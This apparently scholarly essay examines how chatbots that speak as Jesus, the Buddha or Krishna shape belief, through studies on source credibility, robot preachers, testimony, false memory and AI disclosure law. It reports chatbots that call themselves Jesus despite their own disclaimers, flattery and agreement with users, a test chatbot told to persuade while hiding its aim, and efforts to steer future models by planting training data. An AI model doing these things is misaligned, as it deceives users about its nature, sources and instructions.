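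*Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?* (Kara-Yakoubian et al., 2021) tested how people respond to impressive-sounding but meaningless statements. Across two experiments with 571 participants, people looked for a meaning when the supposed speaker was someone they admired, such as the Dalai Lama, but not when it was someone like Kim Kardashian. They also liked the admired speakers' statements more and found them more profound, so the findings fit both Lorge and Asch.

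The speaker made no difference to this search for meaning when the statements were mundane or motivational. Most replies from simulated teachers are probably closer to these than to nonsense. For example, GitaGPT told a young man who had failed his exams to focus on his actions, which is easy to understand. The guru effect is more likely with a simulated Laozi or Zen master, from whom users expect cryptic remarks. The *Daodejing* is obscure too, but scholars have debated its lines for some two thousand years, and a puzzled reader can look up their conclusions. A cryptic line that a model has just generated has no commentary and may not mean anything.

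Defenders of simulated sages could cite another result from Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues. By the researchers' measures, participants reasoned more wisely about the nonsense when an admired person had supposedly said it. A generated riddle might therefore prompt useful reflection even if it means nothing. But it would be a mistake to credit Laozi with the resulting insight, because it would be the user's own.

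### The Einstein effect

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on this question, which compared spiritual and scientific authority among 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each participant read two passages of 37 or 38 words that an online generator had assembled from New Age buzzwords. One appeared beside an image of a man in robes against a purple galaxy, introduced as a spiritual authority in world religions. The other appeared beside an image of a man in an old-fashioned suit against a chalkboard of equations, introduced as an authority in particle physics. The researchers invented both men's names and varied which passage went with which man.

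On a seven-point credibility scale, the scientist's nonsense scored 0.70 points higher on average than the guru's, and it scored higher in every country. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's. This does not necessarily mean that most people believed either man, since the median rating was exactly the midpoint, which many participants may have chosen because they were unsure.

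Religious people rated both passages as more credible than other people did, and the difference was larger for the guru's passage. The scientist's lead shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. It would be about 0.49 points for someone one standard deviation more religious than average and 0.28 for someone two above. The scientist kept a lead at every level of religiosity, although the researchers had expected very religious people to prefer the guru.

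For simulated teachers, the interaction matters more than the overall gap. It suggests that the same spiritual voice will carry more weight with believers, who are also the most likely customers for a religious app. The size of the effect may be quite different, because the guru in the experiment, "Saul J. Adrian", was a stranger, while a Christian's trust in Jesus rests on years of worship.

Hoogeveen and colleagues did not test the passages without a speaker, so their results don't show whether the guru made the nonsense more or less credible. *Who said it?* (2020) made that comparison by having participants rate the profundity of statements presented alone, inside a short story, or under the name of a famous author such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama. The famous names made nonsense seem more profound, but their effect on meaningful quotations was inconsistent. Good advice may be persuasive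 enough that a name adds little.

### Moral advice from ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on a chatbot's moral advice. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked its first public version several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and some against, and the researchers kept three of each.

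They then recruited 1,851 Americans, each of whom read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people normally approve of the switch and reject the push. Some participants saw the advice attributed to ChatGPT, and others saw the same advice attributed to "a moral advisor".

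The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Its effect was almost the same under either name. In the bridge version, the difference between the two sources fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made varied with the advice they had read.

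These results come from the 767 participants, 41% of the total, who could correctly identify both the advice and the adviser. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest, but people who remember advice have probably paid more attention to it, so the effect may be smaller among users in general. The study also had no group without advice, so it is unclear how far each answer moved people from their starting point.

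The experiment is often cited as a warning about how readily people follow chatbots, but it also suggests that the text mattered more than the name attached to it. The same paragraph was about equally persuasive whether it was attributed to a machine or to "a moral advisor", so its arguments, or simply receiving a recommendation, may explain most of the effect. Still, this is a weak test of what a name can do, because an anonymous advisor is not a revered figure.

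*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the experiment in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, and it also affected some decisions that were not about morality. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change, and advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect. People who were especially afraid of making a wrong decision followed both kinds of adviser more, regardless of how much they trusted AI. If this holds for simulated teachers, they will have the most influence over users who fear making a wrong decision, including those who distrust AI.

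*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT became more utilitarian from one version to the next on two famous moral dilemmas, meaning it was more willing to harm one person for the good of several. The paper did not test personas, but a simulated Buddha running on such a model could also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many after a routine update. Its name and instructions would stay the same, so a user would have every reason to think the Buddha had always taught this.

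### Robot preachers

Evidence against authority transfer comes from places of worship. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, starts from the idea that people trust religious leaders who show that they believe what they preach. The most convincing way for leaders to show this is to do something that would leave them worse off if the belief were false. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe can prove his sincerity by eating it, and a celibate priest similarly shows his faith by what he gives up. A robot has no beliefs and gives nothing up, so it cannot show sincerity in this way.

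The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar delivers sermons. Its makers designed it to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, which makes it the closest thing in these experiments to a simulated teacher. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, and gave each of them 1,000 yen (about $8) to keep or donate to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80% donated something, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors rated the human preacher's credibility at 3.51 on a five-point scale and Mindar's at 3.12.

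Visitors chose which preacher to hear, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The sermons also differed, and Mindar's came with special effects. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier gifts, but these adjustments cannot account for every difference between the groups.

Mindar's average score was slightly above the midpoint, which is surprisingly high given the questions. One was whether the preacher believes the message of the sermon, and another was whether its reason for not harming others is religious. A visitor who took these questions literally should have given a machine the lowest mark. Some visitors may have credited Mindar with beliefs, or they may have been polite about the temple's robot.

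The second study was an experiment in a Taoist temple in Singapore. A robot and a human preacher delivered the same sermon, drawn from two chapters of the *Daodejing*, on different days chosen at random. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points lower than the human on the five-point scale. Those who heard the robot also donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. Because the researchers randomised days rather than visitors, and had only two weeks, the evidence is weaker than 239 independent comparisons would be. But the wording cannot explain the result, because both preachers gave the same sermon.

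In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. According to Medical Xpress (2023), those who were told that an advanced AI program had written it found it less credible, because they thought such a program was less able to think or feel like a human. This study is closer to the case of a chatbot, since there was no physical robot whose appearance could have put readers off.

These findings differ from those on ChatGPT's moral advice, where the machine's name made little difference, but the experiments measured different things. Krügel and colleagues asked people to judge a dilemma, and a good argument can help with that whoever wrote it. Jackson and colleagues asked listeners whether the preacher was a sincere believer and a good role model, and whether they would support the temple. Someone could follow a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with his brother without regarding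 it as a religious leader.

### Name, interface and setting

A simulated teacher combines a revered name with a machine, and the two may have opposite effects on how much weight users give its words. The founders of traditions and schools made sacrifices that showed their commitment to what they taught, at least in the accounts their followers left. Socrates drank the hemlock, and the Buddha left a life of luxury. A chatbot that speaks as Socrates reminds users of a man who died for his views, but the program itself risks nothing. It is an open question whether the reminder makes the chatbot more convincing or draws attention to this difference.

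The interface could increase or reduce the weight users give the words. A lifelike face might make users forget they are talking to a machine, but a slight delay in its lip movements might keep reminding them, a problem plain text avoids. Hoogeveen and colleagues changed the photograph, background, name and profession together, so their results do not show which of these mattered. An app also changes several cues at once when it gives its avatar robes and soft light.

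The setting also matters, because a church that installs a simulated Jesus appears to vouch for it, though it may lose trust by doing so. In Singapore, visitors rated the temple itself 0.80 points lower on days when the robot preached. The researchers in Kyoto left out 24 visitors who had come specifically to see Mindar. Everyone who downloads Text With Jesus is like those 24 in having sought out the machine. The robot in Kyoto reduced donations mainly among visitors who found human preachers highly credible, and made almost no difference among those who rated human preachers low. Someone who has lost faith in the clergy may therefore have little reason to rate a chatbot below a human preacher.

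The balance could also change with time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted, but later tended to separate the content from its source and accept it. A user who discounts advice because it came from a chatbot may remember only the advice a month later. The name could also fade from memory, and the advice would then lose whatever authority the name had added. But if people remember the name "Jesus" for longer than they remember that they were using an app, the chatbot will become more authoritative after the conversation ends.

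### A direct test of authority transfer

Two findings are fairly well established. Experiments with human speakers found that an admired name can make obscure words seem deeper, and comparisons between machines and people found that worshippers trust a machine preacher less than a human one. It is reasonable to infer from the first finding that a chatbot gains trust by calling itself Jesus, but none of these experiments tested that. The Kyoto experiment compared the robot Mindar with a human preacher, not with a version of the robot that didn't look like a deity.

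A direct test would give everyone the same advice and change only the stated source. One group would be told it came from an AI assistant, a second that it came from an AI speaking as the Buddha, and a third that it was the Buddha's own words from scripture. A fourth would be given no source. If the second group agreed with the advice more than the first, the difference would measure authority transfer. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much less people trust the Buddha's words when a machine delivers them. Detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would require roughly 400 people in each group, and testing whether Buddhists respond differently from others would require more.

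Participants should also explain the advice in their own words, as Asch's students did, because two people can give it the same rating and understand it differently. Some texts should be obscure and others plain, since earlier results differ between the two kinds. A second round of questions a month later would show whether people still remembered that a machine had been involved.

The hardest part would be choosing a text that sounds plausible from both an assistant and the Buddha. Otherwise, participants would reject one of the sources, as some of Asch's students did with Johnston. A passage that fits both is likely to be general and mild, so the experiment would reveal little about stranger or stricter teachings. Those would need separate trials, ideally with people who know the scriptures well enough to object.

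## From a chatbot's answer to a belief about the tradition

Suppose a woman tells a simulated Buddha about a long quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot replies, "Whoever forgives first is already free." The advice may be good, but her only evidence that Buddhism teaches it is the reply itself. The strength of that evidence depends on who, if anyone, vouches for the reply and on how the chatbot produced it.

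### Taking someone's word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that much of what people know about history, science and one another comes from testimony, or what others tell them. Religious history is an extreme case. Nobody alive heard the Buddha speak, so even a scholar of early Buddhism relies on reciters, scribes and translators.

On one account, it is reasonable to rely on what other people say because they answer for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. If a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella, you have evidence that it is raining. If he tells you that it is raining, you also have his word, and you can complain to him if the street turns out to be dry. Moran calls what the speaker provides a "guarantee" of truth, as quoted by Goldberg,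 another philosopher of testimony.

A guarantee from someone who is usually wrong gives the listener little reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some defenders of this view, including Moran, add that the speaker must be reliable. A monk who tells the woman that the Buddha taught forgiveness can meet both conditions. He has studied the discourses, she can ask him which one he means, and other monks will think less of him if he made it up.

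### Who stands behind the sentence

The chatbot answers under the Buddha's name. If it quotes a real discourse, it is the latest copyist in a chain of witnesses leading back towards him. But if it composed the sentence itself, he neither said it nor authorised anyone to say it for him.

Philosophers disagree about whether the model itself can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists nine works, the earliest from 2010, that say chatbots can. Williams and Bayne weigh the arguments in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). Advanced chatbots defend their claims, give reasons and often withdraw a claim when a user shows it is wrong, much as people do. But assertion also seems to require understanding, beliefs and something to lose. Williams and Bayne describe a thought experiment by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in which a thermometer has a button for complaints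 and recalibrates itself after enough of them. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing people's trust is not bad for it, so it asserts nothing. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots. Williams and Bayne prefer a middle category, "proto-assertion", and compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day.

The case that a chatbot makes assertions is weaker when it speaks as a persona. Williams and Bayne note that chatbots can switch between stating facts and pretending, and that people worry less about false statements in a story they have asked for. A model told to speak as the Buddha is closer to telling a story. Williams and Bayne also cite truth probes as evidence that models have something like beliefs. But when Sturgeon and colleagues probed their fine-tuned personas, false claims that the figure would have accepted scored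 only half as high as claims that were true both then and now (0.43 against 0.86). The model playing Darwin therefore says things that the probe does not clearly classify as true, much as an actor playing Darwin speaks lines without asserting them.

The operator could instead be the one who stands behind the chatbot's words. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by Philip Nickel, who imagines a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter makes the request on her father's behalf. In the same way, a police department could stand behind the traffic fines that its AI system issues. Williams and Bayne object that most chatbots have nobody in the father's position, because no person composes or approves their sentences. The operator of a simulated teacher comes closer to that position, having chosen the teacher and written the instructions.

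Operators differ, however, in what they will vouch for. Jeff Tinsley of Just Like Me calls his product a reflection of Jesus's teachings, which comes close to endorsing its replies as a whole. Alizabeth James of Jesus Interactive says that her avatar makes no theological claim, so she does not guarantee what it tells users about Christianity. Users may not know this, since the avatar speaks like a spokesman for Jesus, even though a company gave it that role.

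Courts face the narrower question of who is responsible for harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the Garcia lawsuit against Character.AI. The complaint held the company responsible for its chatbots' words, even though it does not control them precisely. The company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible. But a court could make a company pay for harm without deciding whether it had vouched for a chatbot's statement about Krishna.

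In most cases, then, nobody has vouched for what the chatbot told the woman about Buddhism's teachings. She may still learn from it, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* discusses the view that a listener can gain knowledge from a sentence as long as the relevant information reliably causes it, even if nobody asserts the sentence.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) shows why that cause can matter. A laboratory and a text-only language model might both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The laboratory has calibration standards and records that can expose a wrong reading, whereas the model produces the number because such numbers are common in such reports. The model benefits from corrections people made before its training, because their effects survive in the texts it learned from,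 but to catch a new mistake it needs a current connection to the facts, such as a database or a reviewer. For the sentence about forgiveness, the Buddhist discourses are the equivalent of the laboratory's standards, and a chatbot that cannot consult them has nothing to compare its sentence with.

### Playing along

The woman may reply that she never took the sentence as a statement of fact. She knows the Buddha died long ago, and she was playing along.

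The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use his account to distinguish two forms. When a child pretends that a couch is a fire engine, the fun is in the imagined fire, and a bathtub would work just as well. When someone tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there, they are also pretending, in a sense, that some stars make up a hunter. But they do it to find a real place in the sky, and they needn't think about the pretence while they use it.

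People can use a simulated teacher in either way. Someone who argues with Socrates for fun, as a reader might enjoy a novel about him, need not conclude anything about the historical Socrates. Someone who asks Krishna about duty to learn what Hinduism teaches is using the pretence as two friends might use Orion to find a star. Orion is useful because both friends can see the stars, and the chatbot is useful in this way only if it points to a real text. If it gives a verse number, the user can look up the verse, but if it gives only a sentence in Krishna's voice, she has only the pretence to go on.

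Magnus and colleagues argue that make-believe cannot work this way for a chatbot's apologies. An apology is something a speaker does, so a user who pretends that the chatbot has apologised learns nothing about the world outside the conversation. Much religious speech works the same way. When a simulated Jesus says "I forgive you", the user can play along, but she does not learn whether anyone has forgiven her.

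Make-believe is least likely to mislead when everyone expects the character to be unreliable. *If These Walls Could Talk* includes a design for a museum character, a Viking sorceress who invites visitors to choose a rune and then gives them a printed prophecy. Few visitors will base decisions on the prophecy. But according to the same paper, a model may have trouble signalling that its character is unreliable without breaking the role. The problem is worse with a revered teacher such as the Buddha, because people expect him to be right.

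### A worked example with assumed numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how much the reply should change the woman's belief. All the numbers in this example are assumed.

Before asking, she thinks there is a 30% chance that Buddhism teaches what the chatbot is about to say. At that rate, Buddhism would teach 300 of 1,000 such claims and would not teach the other 700. The table compares a good scholar with a mediocre chatbot.

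| Source | Claims it makes that Buddhism teaches | Claims it makes that Buddhism does not teach | How many times likelier it is to make a claim if Buddhism teaches it | Chance that Buddhism teaches a claim the source makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 270 of 300 (90%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 9 | 270 of 340, or 79% |
| Chatbot | 180 of 300 (60%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 1.5 | 180 of 460, or 39% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. Her starting odds are 3 to 7. The scholar's word multiplies them by nine, giving 27 to 7, while the chatbot's reply multiplies them by only 1.5, giving 4.5 to 7.

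If she treats the chatbot like the scholar, she will be 79% confident when the reply justifies only 39%. She has understood the sentence correctly, and her confidence would be reasonable if a scholar had said it, but she is mistaken about what kind of source it came from.

The ratio is what matters. A chatbot that endorsed every claim would never miss a real teaching, but its endorsement would leave her belief at 30%. Its endorsement of comforting general advice is nearly as uninformative, because a model trained to be helpful might recommend forgiveness under almost any teacher's name. The ratio also falls when a chatbot tends to agree with the user, since it would have told her what she hoped to hear whether or not the teaching was real.

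Asking the chatbot again adds less support for a claim than asking an independent source. If six independent sources, each as weak as this chatbot, all made the same claim, the woman could be 83% confident in it. Six matching replies from one model, or from six apps that run on it, justify less confidence because they share the same training and will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Real ratios will vary with the claim. A simulated Jesus that recites the golden rule may be as good a source as the scholar in the table. The ratio is probably lower for exact rules and citations, which the models tested in IslamicLegalBench often made up.

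### Learning facts from stories

Even if the woman gives the reply no more weight than it deserves when she reads it, she may forget to do so later. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that contained claims about the real world, some of them false. On a general knowledge test soon afterwards, the readers repeated the errors as well as the correct facts. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. A week later, it was strongest for questions that were also on the first test.

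The readers were aware of using the stories to answer questions. But after reading a false fact, they were also more likely to believe that they had known it before the experiment, even when hardly anyone who had not read the story gave that answer. Someone who had used a simulated Buddha might likewise remember that a saying came from the chatbot and also feel that she had heard it at a temple years ago.

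Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) stress in *Memory of Fictional Information* that people usually keep fact and fiction apart. They suggest that people do this by asking whether the content is plausible, by recalling where it came from, and through a mental link between the memory and the idea of fiction. A simulated teacher makes each of these harder to use. An invented saying about forgiveness is more plausible than a unicorn, and an app that also quotes real scripture is not clearly fiction. Gander and colleagues also point out that a novel can mix real and invented elements, so each piece of information needs its own label in memory. If a chatbot's reply joins a real verse to an invented explanation, the user would have to label it sentence by sentence.

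In later experiments of this kind, students repeated more of the errors when the narrator seemed knowledgeable than when she was forgetful, so people may be more likely to repeat a chatbot's errors when it speaks as the Buddha. Warnings may not be enough to prevent this, since students in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) relied on the stories just as much after being warned about errors.

Corrections can work better, at least for news. In *Debriefing works*, participants read fake news stories and later learned that the researchers had invented them. At a follow-up, they rated the stories more than a quarter lower for truthfulness. But some participants may have remembered the stories without realising they came from the study.

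None of these experiments involved chatbots or religious teachings. A believer may be more careful about her own religion than a student is about the name of the largest ocean. But someone new to Buddhism has little knowledge to check a saying against, and may be using the chatbot for that reason.

### Fifteen interviews with Bangladeshi Hindus

*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes how believers use these systems, based on interviews with 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh, ten men and five women aged 25 to 63. The interviews averaged 40 minutes and covered chatbots, images and videos.

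Several interviewees valued the access to scripture that AI gave them. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied the scriptures closely asks AI whether a verse fits her situation, such as stress at the office or her family's expectations. She called it "kind of like a bridge". This is a sensible way to use a chatbot, because she can read the verse for herself. A 31-year-old man who is not a Brahmin (a member of the priestly caste) said that caste rules forbid him to touch certain scriptures. He uses AI as "a loophole" to find out what they contain. He was not sure that the answers were accurate, but he could ask without feeling judged. Such access is useful to people who do not feel able to ask a priest, even if a priest might be more reliable.

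The same people also noticed errors and omissions. When the woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, it described the god Rama instead. Das and colleagues describe a broader pattern of "theological flattening", in which one strand of Hinduism stands in for all of it. A 35-year-old man found a Gita chatbot confident but generic. He thought AI systems favoured popular stories about gods with human forms and neglected the philosophy of a formless ultimate reality. A 27-year-old woman complained that when a Sanskrit word has several meanings, AI presents one as definitive.

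"Hinduism teaches this" can refer to what a Hindu text says or to what Hindus practise. A 33-year-old man who asked a chatbot about caste received what he called a textbook answer, that it is based on "qualities and duties". The answer resembles verse 4:13 of the Gita, where Krishna says that he created the four classes according to people's qualities and actions. But the man said that caste in Bangladesh does not work that way, and Das and colleagues emphasise that people inherit their status and face exclusion because of it. The answer is defensible as a summary of the text but misleading about how Hindus have practised caste. A user who had asked about the religion as a whole might not notice that the answer covered only the text.

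The clearest examples of invented teaching came from videos. A 31-year-old man had seen many in which an AI-generated Krishna says things that are not in the Gita. In one, Krishna warns that destiny will make you cry if you make "the person who loves you cry". The man and his friends used to laugh at such posts, which they called "Instagram Gita", because they were obviously written by people who did not know the scripture. Now that Krishna himself seems to be speaking, the man feels that he would be laughing at the god. His discomfort is partly a religious objection to the imitation, but it also affects how errors get corrected, because mockery was one way he and his friends marked a saying as false.

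Fifteen interviews can show that people have these experiences and help to explain them, but not how common the experiences are, among Bangladesh's roughly 13 million Hindus or anywhere else. Das and colleagues say that they did not intend their findings to be generalised. They recruited people through their own networks, Facebook groups and community outreach, and looked for people who already had some exposure to AI. The interviews also can't show how many people the Krishna videos misled. The man who described the videos knew the Gita well enough to spot the inventions, but someone who believed them would have had no reason to mention them as a problem.

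### How an invented saying spreads

Suppose the woman with the quarrel tells a friend, "The Buddha taught that whoever forgives first is already free." The friend can reasonably assume that the woman read this in a book or heard it from a teacher, and may repeat it on that assumption. The woman has now vouched, without good grounds, for a sentence that nobody had vouched for when the chatbot produced it. Philosophers debate whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it on. If it can only pass it on, the friend does not know that the Buddha taught this, however honest the woman is, because the woman didn't know it either.

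Repetition can then look like confirmation. If ten websites copy the saying from the same screenshot, they provide no more evidence than the screenshot did. A reader who counts them as ten sources makes the same mistake as someone who asks one chatbot ten times and counts each answer as a separate source.

Some of this is already happening, at least by the interviewees' accounts. Besides the Krishna videos, a 27-year-old man described Facebook videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens years of bad luck to anyone who does not share them. He compared them to older leaflets that promised luck or threatened misfortune. The practice is not new, but a video in which the goddess herself appears to speak is more convincing than a leaflet. These accounts show that invented words reach believers under a deity's name, but not that any particular saying has gone from a chatbot's reply to general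 acceptance as scripture.

Invented sayings could also enter the training data of later models. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, explain that a model does not learn during a conversation and that each user's conversation is hidden from the others. But developers can use conversations to train later models, which takes weeks or months. Generated scripture also reaches the public web. Shanahan and Singler published a long exchange in which Claude 3 Opus, after elaborate prompting, speaks as Maitreya, the future Buddha in Buddhist tradition, and addresses "Sentient beings, lost in the dream of separation". They also mention people who hope to influence future AI by planting chosen material in its training data.

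Each step is therefore possible, but it is still conjecture that a later model will present an earlier model's invention as a genuine saying of the Buddha. Shanahan and Singler do not report a case. To document one, a researcher would need a saying that a model is known to have composed on a certain date, a search that found no earlier trace of it, and a later model that attributed it to the Buddha without looking it up online. A single post would probably have little influence, but a widely copied saying could make the later model more likely to repeat things the Buddha never taught. Corrections can enter the training data too, but only if somebody recognises the saying as an invention and publishes a correction.

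## What disclosure tells users and what it changes

Operators could prevent some of these mistakes by telling users more about the chatbot. Identity disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Source disclosure means telling them which words come from which text and which the model composed. Intent disclosure means telling them what the operator instructed the system to do, and for whom.

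The woman who asked a simulated Buddha about her sister could be mistaken in several ways. If she thinks a monk typed "Whoever forgives first is already free", identity disclosure will correct her. More likely, she knows that a program wrote the reply but assumes it was repeating something the Buddha said. She then needs source disclosure, such as a note that the model composed the sentence without consulting any text. She may also think the reply was a considered response to her quarrel, although the operator has instructed the model to comfort everyone and contradict nobody. Only intent disclosure would show her that she would have received much the same reply however badly she had treated her sister.

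An operator can fully disclose one kind of information and leave out others. For example, a chatbot could cite every verse correctly while following an undisclosed instruction to pick only verses that suit one church. Its users would know where the words came from but still get a slanted view of the religion.

### What five Jesus chatbots told users

Some operators disclose that their chatbot is an AI, but the chatbot then contradicts them. *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots' challenge for theology* (Verhoef, 2025), written in Afrikaans with an English summary, compares how five Jesus chatbots present themselves on their web pages and in conversation. The comparison covers six questions about each chatbot: how the page introduces it, how it greets users, who it says it is, who developed and endorses it, whether there is a hell, and what it costs. Only the questions about identity and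 hell seem to have been put to the chatbots. The other answers came from the web pages and opening screens.

| Chatbot and developer | Description on its web page | Answer when asked who it is | Answer when asked whether there is a hell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Jesus (SupremeChaos) | An AI version of Jesus that knows it is an AI | Jesus Christ, the son of God, who died for humanity's sins | Yes, a place of eternal torment |
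| Virtual Jesus (AllStars Productions) | An app that brings users closer to Jesus's teachings | Jesus Christ, the Son of God and saviour of humanity | Yes, eternal separation from God |
| Jesus AI (Mike Furman) | Jesus Christ, the Son of God | Jesus, son of God | Yes, for those who reject God's love |
| Text With Jesus (Catloaf Software) | "A Divine Connection in Your Pocket" | Jesus Christ, here to share love and wisdom | A heavy topic; God wants everyone to come to him |
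| Ask Jesus (WeBible) | A way to ask Jesus for guidance | "A humble vessel" for the wisdom of scripture | A question that has stirred people through the ages |

The page for AI Jesus has the most candid disclosure of the five, but the chatbot greets users with "It is I, Jesus Christ". A disclaimer at the end of the page for Text With Jesus denies that the app provides divine insight or has any divine consciousness, yet its chatbot answered, "I am Jesus Christ". Ask Jesus opens with "Hi, I'm Jesus", but when asked directly it called itself a vessel for guidance from scripture, the closest any of the five came to a disclosure in conversation.

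Three of the chatbots said outright that hell exists, while Text With Jesus and Ask Jesus were more careful. Verhoef attributes the difference to the underlying models and their data, but the operators' prompts or chance could also explain it. Source disclosure would have been useful when Virtual Jesus spoke of "eternal separation" from God, a phrase common in modern preaching. In the Gospels, Jesus speaks of fire, outer darkness and eternal punishment, but never uses that phrase.

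None of the five chatbots named a church as its developer or endorser. WeBible presents itself as a Christian service and operates mainly in South Korea, under the name Chowon. All five were free and carried advertisements. Verhoef predicts that operators will gradually adjust the theology to whatever is most popular, because long visits bring in more advertising revenue. The audit did not follow the chatbots over time, so this is conjecture. But users cannot rule it out, because none of the introductions Verhoef quotes describes the operator's instructions to the chatbot.

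Operators can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so any of these chatbots may now introduce itself differently. A simulated Jesus can make the disclosure during the conversation, as the Just Like Me avatar did when it said it was not the living Christ.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Shortly before that date, an amending regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

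The Act places this duty on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Even if it uses OpenAI's language model, the maker of a Jesus app must therefore tell its European users clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are talking to an AI. A disclaimer at the bottom of a web page may come too late for someone who goes straight to the app.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception for cases where it is "obvious" that the user is dealing with an AI. Under the Act, it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A user who knows that Jesus isn't sending the text messages could still suppose that a pastor or volunteer is, which weakens any argument by an operator that the exception applies. Nor is it obvious to the ChatwithGod users who ask whether they are really talking to God. According to Mishcon de Reya's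 *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, the European Commission gives the exception only a limited scope, so a cautious operator would add the label.

Article 50 also covers synthetic voices, images and video. Providers must mark this content so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now applies to them too. A mark inside an audio file could remain when a user forwards a spoken message from "Mary" to a friend.

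Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as audio or visual content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake video of the Dalai Lama clearly qualifies. An animated Krishna might not, because viewers are unlikely to mistake it for a recording of an existing person. A Jesus who looks like a living actor is harder to classify. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

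American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with the user. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to disclose that such a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also repeat this reminder at least every three hours. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all users of AI companions. Both states require a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws would probably cover a simulated Jesus that remembers a user's troubles and brings them up in later conversations, but perhaps not one in a chapel that does not remember its visitors.

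None of these rules requires an operator to identify which sentences come from scripture or to publish the system prompt. An operator can comply by displaying a banner that says its simulated Buddha is an AI, even if the chatbot then invents a discourse.

### Telling users that it is an AI

The European Commission (2026) said in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* that the transparency duties would reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". A label can prevent users from being deceived about whether they are talking to a machine, but experiments suggest that it does much less to weaken a chatbot's influence.

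Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in the week before Article 50 took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate a policy, discuss it with a chatbot and then rate it again. The researchers told the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to argue for the policy with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat.

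Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it recalled it afterwards. But they learned little from it, because 98 to 99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who were shown no label remembered seeing one.

But labels can also fail when people do not already know who wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. In the group without a label, only 31% thought the author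 was an AI. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points. Support rose about one point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

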